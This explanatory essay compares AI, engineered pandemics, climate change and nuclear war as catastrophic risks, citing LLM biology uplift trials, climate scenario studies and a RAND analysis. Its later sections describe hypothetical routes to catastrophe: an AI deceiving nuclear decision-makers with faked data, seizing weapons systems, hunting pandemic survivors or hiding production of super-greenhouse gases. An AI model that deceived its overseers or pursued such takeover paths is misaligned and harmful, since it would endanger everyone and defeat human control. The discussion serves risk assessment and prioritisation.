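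*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance per year that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. Over a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 26% if the yearly chance stayed at 0.3%, and about 78% if it stayed at 1.5%.

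According to Moulange, AI already had that ability in early 2025. The best model scored about 45% on a difficult virology test, compared with about 40% for the best human teams and 22% for individual experts answering questions in their own fields.

However, answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together represent the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

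Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

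*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result because so few people finished. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for beginners, but not against a modest one.

The result also surprised forecasters and experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%, about five times the true figure, and the virologists were furthest off at 40%. After learning the result, most of the participants answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The experts in the earlier survey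 may have overestimated AI's practical value in the same way, which is a reason to treat their 1.5% estimate with caution.

The trial is less reassuring about later models. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, said the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. If the main obstacle had been poor lab skills, a better chatbot would make little difference, but developers can correct bad advice, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

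AI already helps beginners a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

People with scientific training may also be a greater worry than beginners. Moulange thinks AI helps most those who have real training but could not succeed alone, because beginners are likely to fail even with help and the best state laboratories need none. He says that in small tests by Anthropic, AI has begun to improve the performance of people with doctorates. Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that he was more concerned about the hundreds of thousands of scientists with advanced degrees, and the governments that might employ them, than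 about an untrained attacker.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have so far had a fairly limited effect on the risk, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr. He worries more about models trained directly on biological data. The third premise is therefore plausible for skilled groups, but the evidence that it holds for ordinary people is still weak.

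### Whether a pathogen could kill everyone

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 ranged from about 1% to 3%, depending on the group. For extinction, they ranged from 0.002% to 1%. The AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI was 3%, three times the highest estimate for extinction from a biological catastrophe. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, both superforecasters and experts thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

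The critical review of *The Precipice* gives reasons for a low figure. Its author argues that extinction would require five things:

1. A pathogen capable of killing everyone must be biologically possible.
2. Someone must learn how to make it.
3. Someone must want to make and release it, and manage to do so.
4. Governments everywhere must fail to contain it.
5. Medicine must fail to stop it.

He thinks each of these is doubtful. Five probabilities multiplied together give Ord's 1 in 30 only if they average about 51%. If each were 20%, the result would be about 1 in 3,100. The calculation shows how much confidence Ord's figure requires at every step, but it is probably too favourable to the sceptic, because the steps are not independent. A group clever enough to design such a pathogen might also design it to defeat vaccines, and many groups could try over a century.

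The first step is the hardest to believe. The reviewer takes 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. Ebola, the deadliest disease he knows of that passes easily between people, kills up to 90% of those it infects. If everyone on Earth caught a disease that lethal, about 800 million people would survive. He also sees no way to test an extinction weapon, because its makers would need large numbers of human subjects in different climates and could hardly hide the experiment.

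A disease that killed everyone it infected would still have to reach everyone to cause human extinction. Murphy (2021), in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, points out that some people live in bunkers, on submarines or among the 100 to 200 peoples who have no contact with the outside world. He thinks at least a few hundred or a few thousand people would escape and could rebuild over many generations. But a hostile superintelligent AI could search for survivors. Murphy is not a biologist, and he says there may be biological dangers he has not heard of. Still, his argument gives someone who cares mainly about extinction a good reason to rank AI first.

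A student of biomedical engineering replied that a pandemic on this scale would almost certainly be deliberate, and that the attackers might shelter from it and then kill the survivors by other means. This is possible, but it makes an already very difficult plan harder, because the attackers would need to protect themselves from their own weapon and keep an organised force together while the rest of the world collapsed.

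Mirror life is a more serious answer to Murphy. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. Adamala and colleagues fear that immune systems would fail to recognise these bacteria properly, and that the viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria could not attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants repeatedly. Someone who waited out the first wave in a bunker would return to a contaminated world with fewer crops and animals to eat.

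The scientists say they "cannot rule out" this, but they are not forecasting it. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They think the ability to do so is at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

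Mirror life fits awkwardly with the argument that pathogens should rank above AI because pandemics are real and AI catastrophe is speculative. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and few people could try. A mirror bacterium might kill everyone, which the pathogens that have killed millions could not plausibly do, but it is at least as hypothetical as a hostile AI.

### If AI makes pathogens more dangerous

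Those who rank AI first also argue that if capable AI makes biological attacks easier, slowing or securing AI reduces both dangers. By the experts' estimates in the 2025 survey, the new AI abilities would account for four-fifths of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. Moulange reports that George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the mirror-life warning, fears that AI could make it possible to create mirror bacteria in less than ten years.

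80,000 Hours adds that a misaligned AI system might use a pathogen as a weapon or a threat, because this would take fewer resources than, for example, launching a nuclear missile. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

This reply works better for some kinds of AI safety work than for others. Slowing the development of more capable models would delay any help they could give to attackers. Making a model do what its user wants would not protect anyone if the user wanted a weapon. The model would have to refuse, and its developer would have to stop people from getting round the refusal or stealing the model. None of this would remove the 0.3% risk that the experts expected without the new AI abilities, because the Soviet Union built biological weapons without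 AI and a pathogen can leak from a laboratory without it.

Advocates of work on pathogens answer that their defences do not depend on where a disease comes from. A good mask filters out a virus whether it arose naturally, escaped from a lab or was designed by an AI system. It therefore helps even if a ranking counts the disaster under AI rather than pandemics. Esvelt prefers physical defences such as masks to vaccines, because an attacker might design a pathogen to evade a particular vaccine and a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute doses.

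The best candidate is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask. According to 80,000 Hours, one costs less than $50, typically filters out 99% of particles and can last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimate that it would cost around $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year, to supply essential workers worldwide, so that they can keep food, water and power running while scientists develop treatments. Many countries still have inadequate stockpiles of protective equipment.

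Other defences would find an outbreak early or slow its spread. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater samples, so they could detect an unfamiliar pathogen before anyone reported symptoms. GCSP recommends lamps whose germ-killing light appears harmless to people, and estimates that they could remove more than 90% of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders and customers, but some do not, and researchers have shown that dangerous orders can pass the screening.

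These defences have limits. A stockpile of masks for essential workers leaves most people unprotected, and Adamala and colleagues think no countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread through the wild. The only good defence against them is to make sure nobody creates them. Masks would also not help against an AI system that gained control through money, hacking or political influence rather than by releasing a pathogen.

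How much defences against pathogens reduce the danger from AI therefore depends on how a hostile system would act. If half of all AI catastrophes would involve a pathogen, a defence that stopped nine in ten pathogens could prevent up to 45% of all AI catastrophes, provided the system had no other weapon to use. But a system able to design a new disease would probably look for another weapon.

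## The case that extreme warming is neglected

People who want climate change ranked higher usually point to its tail risk, the small chance that the planet warms far more than scientists' central estimate. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the possibility that warming could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. His climate figure could be badly wrong if hardly anyone has studied the worst cases.

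### How warming could exceed the forecasts

The most obvious unknown is how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2025 they emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost the same as in 2024, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The UN Environment Programme calculates that current policies could warm the world to 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. If countries kept their latest pledges, the figure would be 2.6°C.

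The same emissions could produce very different temperatures, depending on how much the planet warms each time carbon dioxide doubles. Before industrialization, the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate, doubling that to 560 would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, and doubling it again to 1,120 would add another 3°C. If the true figure is 4.5°C per doubling, the two doublings would warm the planet by 9°C.

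High values for the warming caused by a doubling of CO2 are hard to rule out because warming causes more warming. Suppose that a doubling would by itself warm the planet by 1.2°C, and that each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, for example because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. That extra warming causes more in turn, so the total is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), or 3°C if f is 0.6. If scientists have overestimated f by 0.2, the true total is 2°C, which is 1°C lower. If they have underestimated it by the same amount, the true total is 6°C, which is 3°C higher.

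Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that a doubling of CO2 would bring more than 4.5°C of warming. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range of 2.5–4°C, which they also cite. That range has a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% for values outside it, and more than half of that would have to lie above 4.5°C. Their figure is close to the 1 in 6 that Ord associated with the IPCC's older, wider range.

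Changes in the carbon cycle could also increase warming. Forests, soils and oceans absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit. Warming may reduce the net amount they absorb, since thawing Arctic ground releases carbon dioxide and methane, and drought and fire release carbon from the Amazon. More of each year's emissions would then stay in the air.

Some changes may also be abrupt or impossible to reverse once the planet passes a threshold, or tipping point. In one model, about 2°C of warming commits the West Antarctic ice sheet to melting, and the ice does not regain its present shape even if temperatures return to present levels. Crossing one threshold might make it easier to cross another.

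The most dramatic possibility is that low clouds over the oceans, which reflect sunlight, break up. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which this happens suddenly, at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and warms the planet by about another 8°C. They say carbon dioxide could approach that level by the end of the century, but recent emissions forecasts make this much less likely. The highest emissions scenario that climate modellers adopted this year adds 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. If half of that stays in the air, and about 7.8 billion tonnes raise the concentration by one part per million, the concentration would rise from about 425 to about 670 parts per million.

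### The chance of 3, 4 and 6 degrees

For more than a decade, many studies of climate damage used a scenario called RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which yearly emissions roughly triple by 2100. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. It drops SSP5-8.5 as implausible because clean energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. In the new "medium" scenario, governments keep the policies they had in 2025, while in the "high" scenario they roll them back.

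In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, using 841 combinations of settings that fit what scientists know about the climate. The first two rows of the table give his results for 2100. The chances below them are rough calculations that assume the logarithm of the warming follows a bell curve matching his central estimate and upper limit.

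| Warming by 2100 | Medium | High | Old SSP5-8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 2.9°C | 3.3°C | 4.6°C |
| 5–95% range | 2.2–3.9°C | 2.6–4.4°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| Chance of more than 3°C | 43% | 71% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 4°C | 4% | 14% | 78% |
| Chance of more than 6°C | 0.003% | 0.03% | 7% |

The bell curve works well for 4°C. In May, *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) found a chance of about 2% using a provisional version of the medium scenario, and the curve gives almost the same answer for that version. The figures for 6°C are much less reliable, because 841 runs are too few to measure a chance of 1 in 3,000 and a simple model may miss surprises such as the loss of clouds. The 6°C figures are best read as "far below 1%, unless the model has left out something important".

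Each column also assumes a particular emissions scenario. The scenarios' designers gave them no probabilities and accept that the future might fall outside their range, so the table doesn't give an overall chance of 4°C. The *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the international programme that coordinates climate modelling, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

Only part of the fall in expected warming since SSP5-8.5 reflects real progress. According to Hausfather and colleagues, RCP8.5 was always meant as a worst case, near the 90th percentile of modelled futures without climate policy. Those futures averaged about 3.5°C of warming. They estimate that policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C, and that the rest of the drop comes from correcting the mistake of treating a worst case as the expected outcome.

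The outlook can also get worse. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the UN's forecast is higher this year than last, partly because the United States left the Paris climate agreement. Warming also continues after 2100, and Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 on the medium scenario.

If policies stay as they are, the central estimate of warming by the end of the century is roughly 3°C, and the worst case is higher. Some writers understate that worst case. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* claims that most estimates of worst-case warming by the end of the century are now 3°C or less.

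### What "Climate Endgame" argues

Luke Kemp works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and his ten co-authors include several well-known climate scientists. Their paper argues that scientists know too little to estimate the probability of collapse or extinction, and proposes a programme of research instead.

Part of the case for neglect rests on word counts. *Betting on the best case*, by Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, compares how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how likely that level was. It finds that, relative to their likelihood, the reports mention 1.5°C and 2°C far too often and 3°C and above too rarely. Kemp co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support. His 2022 paper also cites a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, only 189 of which discussed more extreme effects on health or systemic risks such as famine and conflict.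 By then the IPCC had published 14 special reports, none about catastrophe.

Kemp and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C as their targets, so researchers studied those levels of warming. Climate scientists tend to avoid sounding alarmist, and the panel works by consensus, which strengthens that tendency. Disasters that spread from one country or industry to another are also harder to model than a single drought.

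The paper describes several ways that warming could kill huge numbers of people. Famine is the easiest to quantify. At 2°C of warming, the four main maize-growing regions have a 7% chance in any given year of losing more than a tenth of their harvest. At 4°C, the chance is 86%. Losses like that would raise food prices around the world and could starve many people in poor countries. But maize is only one crop, and in Xia's model of a full-scale nuclear war, calories from all crops fall by about 90%. Failed maize harvests would lead to a global catastrophe only if other things also went wrong, such as governments banning exports.

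Conflict is one of them. The paper projects that by about 2070 some 2 billion people will live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today, and many of these places already have unstable governments. The projection assumes 2.8°C of warming by 2070. In the new medium scenario, warming doesn't reach that level until about 2100, which would give people roughly three more decades to adapt or move. Even at the original pace, the link with war is uncertain. The paper says climate has a "complicated relationship with conflict" and is possibly a risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists.

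They also expect warming to change where infectious diseases spread and to create conditions for new outbreaks. Covid-19 showed that an epidemic can cause economic and political trouble far beyond the illness. None of these problems could plausibly cause extinction alone. The fear is that these problems would happen together, each making the others harder for governments to deal with, much as bank failures spread between countries in 2008.

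The fear has some historical support, since climate change played a part in the collapse of some earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that premodern societies are an uncertain guide, because modern countries can ship food to one another. But those connections can also spread failures from one country to another.

### Whether scientists neglect the worst cases

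In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie challenged the claim of neglect in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They counted how often the IPCC's recent reports on climate damage mentioned each scenario, and found that two high-emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, accounted for roughly half of all mentions. Pielke added in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* that researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day based on these two scenarios.

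The critics thought 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100 was a more plausible high-end scenario. In economic models, that much warming causes damage equal to roughly 2–15% of world output, while income per person would still more than double in most countries. The critics also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm, citing the panic about overpopulation that contributed to China's one-child policy. They argued that more attention to catastrophe could crowd out work on more likely futures.

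*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answered that counting scenarios does not measure how much researchers study catastrophe. A scenario describes what people emit. A researcher can use SSP5-8.5, a high-emissions scenario, to calculate crop yields without asking whether governments would fall or go to war. And a catastrophe could happen at moderate warming if societies were fragile enough.

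Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, had already partly supported both sides in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022). He said there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp's paper suggested, but that they mostly covered direct effects and not disasters that lead to further disasters. The two counts can also both be correct, because a search for temperatures would miss a study that mentions only "RCP8.5", even though that scenario involves about 4–5°C of warming.

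Burgess and colleagues show that scientists have studied very hot worlds at length, and the decision to retire SSP5-8.5 supports their view that many of these studies used implausibly high emissions. But they don't show that scientists have studied collapse. Their figures for economic damage don't help much here, because the models behind them assume that growth continues and so can't be used to study what might end it.

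Later evidence favours Kemp on one point. His paper said that the world was heading for 2.1–3.9°C of warming by 2100. Pielke objected that this range came from a study with data only up to 2015, and that newer work put the upper end at 2.9°C. Hausfather's range for current policies is now 2.2–3.9°C, almost the same as the paper's.

The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate the chance of catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues listed five layers in which disaster might occur: emissions, the planet's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies and how people react. They said that if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 5%. Pielke called this a mistake and put the figure at 1 in 10 billion.

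Kemp and Pielke calculated different things. The chance that at least one of the five layers fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so Kemp's sum is correct. Pielke multiplied five 1% chances together, which gives the chance that all five layers fail if they fail independently. Neither assumption is realistic, because a fragile society doesn't collapse if the climate barely changes, and a disaster doesn't require the worst possible result at every step. If any two failures were enough, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. The answer depends almost entirely on how the layers combine, which nobody knows, and the 1% was only an illustration.

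If Kemp is right that extreme warming is neglected, that justifies less confidence in any low estimate of the risk, including Ord's. It does not show that the risk is high, since scientists might study collapse for a decade and find it less likely than they had feared.

BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism* gives another reason to worry about extreme warming, the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem". If harm grows faster with temperature than probability shrinks, the expected harm has no upper limit, and the extreme cases outweigh all others. This is a good argument for cutting emissions as insurance. But it cannot justify ranking climate change above AI, because people who fear AI can make the same argument about equally uncertain extreme outcomes.

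### Hinton's comparison

In May 2023, soon after he left Google's parent company, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. According to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change* (2023), he also called climate change a huge risk and said he didn't want to devalue it. He argued that the remedy for warming is easy to state, because if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be okay, but that it is not at all clear what to do about AI.

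This is a claim about where people most need to find answers, so it does not show that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, since one could say that AI has an equally simple remedy, which is to stop building more powerful systems. Hinton rejected even a six-month pause as "utterly unrealistic", but stopping the use of fossil fuels has also proved very difficult, despite 30 years of climate negotiations and now more than $2 trillion a year of investment in clean energy. Practical obstacles should therefore count against both remedies or neither.

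Stopping emissions would not make everything okay either. Returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, according to the UN report, and some of the lost ice might not return even then. Hinton's argument about knowledge is stronger, because physicists can say roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but nobody can say how much a given safety measure reduces the risk from AI.

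Direct replies from climate researchers are hard to find. Kemp's paper, the letter from its critics and Pielke's essay all leave AI out of the comparison. The field's older comparison is with nuclear war. In 1988 a conference in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be second only to a global nuclear war. Some climate professors signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, but it did not mention climate change.

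### Why some people rank warming low

In *The Precipice*, Ord looked for a way that heat alone could end humanity. The only known candidates were extreme greenhouse effects in which the oceans begin to evaporate away, and he thought it unlikely that human emissions could start one. Short of that, warming would cause terrible suffering and make some regions unbearable, but others would remain habitable, so some people would survive and could rebuild.

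In a book-length 2022 report on climate change and the long-term future, John Halstead built several models of the chance that warming would directly cause extinction and could not get it above 1 in 100,000. He thought that indirect effects, such as a war between great powers, were the more serious danger, though still a small one. Kemp partly agrees, since his case also rests on combinations of disasters, but the two disagree about how much weight to give to combinations that nobody has modelled.

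The new scenarios strengthen the case for a low direct risk. Under the high scenario, the chance of more than 6°C of warming by 2100 is about 1 in 3,000. Even if a tenth of those cases ended in permanent ruin, they would add only about 1 in 30,000 to the risk, well below Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. His estimate therefore leaves plenty of room for things that climate models miss.

Anyone who still ranks climate change level with AI would have to think that much smaller amounts of warming could be ruinous. The chance of passing 4°C on the high scenario is 14%. To match Ord's 10% for AI, about seven in ten of those cases would have to end in extinction or a collapse that people never recover from. To match the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, only about 1 in 36 would have to end that way. So climate change, like nuclear war, can rank at the top only for someone who already doubts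 the high estimates for AI.

Bill Gates made the best-known recent case for worrying less about climate change. In an October 2025 memo, written before that year's UN climate summit, he called it a serious problem, particularly for the poorest countries, but said it would not wipe out humanity. He wanted governments to judge their climate policies by how much they improved people's lives, and to put more effort into health and farming. He compared warming with poverty and disease, not with AI, so his memo doesn't show that AI is the greater danger.

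Scientists' responses were mixed. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, agreed that the UN talks should concentrate on health and well-being, but thought Gates was wrong to imagine that clean technology could spread quickly while everything else stayed the same. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton expected opponents of climate policy to misuse the memo. He had some reason to worry. Hausfather and colleagues report that when modellers retired SSP5-8.5 this year, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

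Few of the scientists who criticised Gates argued that warming will cause extinction. Most of the dispute was about how to prioritise among people now alive. The Lancet Commission also left climate change off its short list of threats that could cause extinction this century.

The Breakthrough Institute says that the death rate from climate and weather extremes has fallen at least 25-fold over the last century or so, even though the planet warmed by nearly 1.5°C. This is strong evidence that wealth and planning save lives in storms and droughts, but weaker evidence that they would do so if several major harvests failed in the same year, because no modern society has had to cope with that at 4°C of warming.

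### Warming as a cause of other disasters

A ranking that counts only deaths from heat and hunger would miss much of what worries Kemp. If drought started a war between nuclear powers, most people would attribute the deaths to nuclear weapons, even though the war might not have happened without the drought. Warming could also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to rebuild farming in a climate that had already disrupted it, and problems that a rich and peaceful world could manage might then be fatal.

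Attempts to stop the warming could create a similar trap. Aircraft could spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet, but the particles fall out within a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic interrupted the flights, decades of suppressed warming would happen very quickly, when governments were least able to cope. Kemp and colleagues say that such a scheme might improve the most likely outcome, but that its worst outcome could be worse than the warming it prevented.

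Ord calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely a "risk factor". To measure one, he compares the total risk in the world as it is with the total risk if people reduced the factor as far as they could. The difference is the factor's contribution, whichever hazard causes the catastrophe. The table applies this method to warming, with Ord's percentages in the first column and invented shares in the second.

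| Hazard | Existential risk within 100 years | Share that would disappear without warming | Contribution of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 5% | 0.17 points |
| AI | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |

On these numbers, warming contributes 0.4 percentage points through other hazards, four times Ord's whole estimate for climate change. Nuclear war has the most believable connection with warming but adds the least, because Ord thinks it is so unlikely to end humanity's prospects. Half of the total comes from AI, where the connection is weak. Perhaps governments quarrelling over water and migrants would find it harder to agree on limits for AI.

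The case for ranking climate change higher because it adds to other risks therefore depends on the estimates of those risks being high. If the risk from AI is 0.38% and not 10%, warming's contribution falls by almost half. Even on Ord's figures, warming would have to be responsible for about 60% of all the existential risk in his table to match AI's 1 in 10. The evidence that warming worsens local conflicts is uncertain and falls far short of supporting such a large share.

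The deaths that could be prevented by removing each risk cannot be added together. If warming causes a drought that leads to a war, and removing either the warming or the weapons would have saved everyone, then all the deaths count toward both risks. Adding the two totals would count the same deaths twice. Anyone who counts the wars that warming might cause as part of its risk also has to do the same for the wars and pandemics that AI might make more likely.

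## Whether an AI catastrophe would work through existing weapons, and where to count it

Some sceptics would count wars and pandemics caused by AI under nuclear weapons and disease. They argue that a computer program can't kill billions of people by itself. It would need nuclear weapons, pathogens or something similar, and the estimates for nuclear war and pandemics already cover such disasters. On this view, AI adds little to the total risk, and listing it separately at the top of the ranking counts the same deaths twice.

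A contributor to an online debate about nuclear risk argued that essentially every path from AI to catastrophe runs through some more concrete danger, and that anyone can get a higher estimate by choosing a broader category. By that method, AI ranks above language models, computers above AI, and subatomic particles above all three, yet nobody concludes that governments should give priority to subatomic particles. This is a fair warning that a category can rank first because it is broad.

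However, the argument does not fit Ord's figures. His estimates for nuclear war, climate change and both kinds of pandemic add up to about 3.5%, so they can't already include a 10% risk from AI. Someone who wants to count AI's share under the weapons has to raise the estimates for the weapons or give a separate reason to think 10% is too high.

### What RAND's team tested

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, is the most careful attempt to trace how an AI catastrophe would work through existing means. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Speaking for himself, he called nuclear war and pandemics "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

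The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

The RAND researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes. A government might deliberately bring AI into its decisions about launching weapons. An AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, with political messages that made a strike seem necessary or with faked technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons through computer networks in a future when safeguards were weak.

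None of these routes led to extinction, even if the AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out to target them all. Bombing the areas with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

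The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for the species to recover. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves, so the AI system would have to find and kill the survivors after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not rule out extinction by this route, but could not say whether it was likely.

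In the third scenario, an AI system arranges for factories to make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth too hot to live on. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They were less sure what AI would contribute, since chemical plants already make such gases and the hard part would be hiding production on that scale.

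They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of killing everyone;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan;
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though he thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

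### How far the study supports the objection

The study gives good reasons to think that killing everyone is very hard, but it doesn't give a probability, so it cannot show where AI belongs in a ranking. It also supports Vermeer's remark less than it might seem to. Nuclear war is more tangible than AI doom, but of the three means his team examined, nuclear weapons were the only one they thought could not cause extinction. Someone who ranks hazards by the chance of extinction would therefore have a reason to rank nuclear war lower.

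The pathogen scenario also reveals a problem with the claim that older estimates already cover AI. An AI system that hunted down survivors would remove the usual reason for thinking that a pandemic could not kill everyone. Pandemic estimates based only on terrorists or a laboratory leak therefore leave out the case that people who fear AI have in mind, so part of the risk is new even though the weapon is old.

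An AI system could also use more than one weapon. Vermeer's team pointed out that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. They added that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A combined attack belongs under both nuclear war and pandemics, so even a strict rule of counting by weapon would not assign it to a single category.

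Three scenarios can't cover every means of catastrophe, either. TRT World's *Contemplating the impact* describes an experiment in which scientists altered a drug-discovery AI system to search for harmful molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 that might be poisonous. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, could imagine AI helping someone spread a poison more quickly, but said this would be "a horrible, awful weapon" and not an existential threat. Her judgement fits RAND's general finding that it is much easier to kill many people than to kill everyone.

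### Walsh's five scenarios

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, took a similar approach in September 2026 but reached a different order. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he listed five scenarios, roughly from the least probable to the most:

1. A superintelligent AI kills us in a way we cannot imagine.
2. A superintelligent AI pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, and uses up everything people need to live.
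3. An AI system makes and releases a biological weapon.
4. AI gets into the command of nuclear weapons, or gives an army false intelligence, and a nuclear war follows.
5. AI damages society so badly that people can no longer support themselves.

He answers the second scenario by arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. Someone who wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters blocking the bulldozers. He sees the growing opposition to data centres as an example of such resistance. His argument is reasonable for a system that has to work through courts and councils, but less so for one that could deceive or replace the officials who run them.

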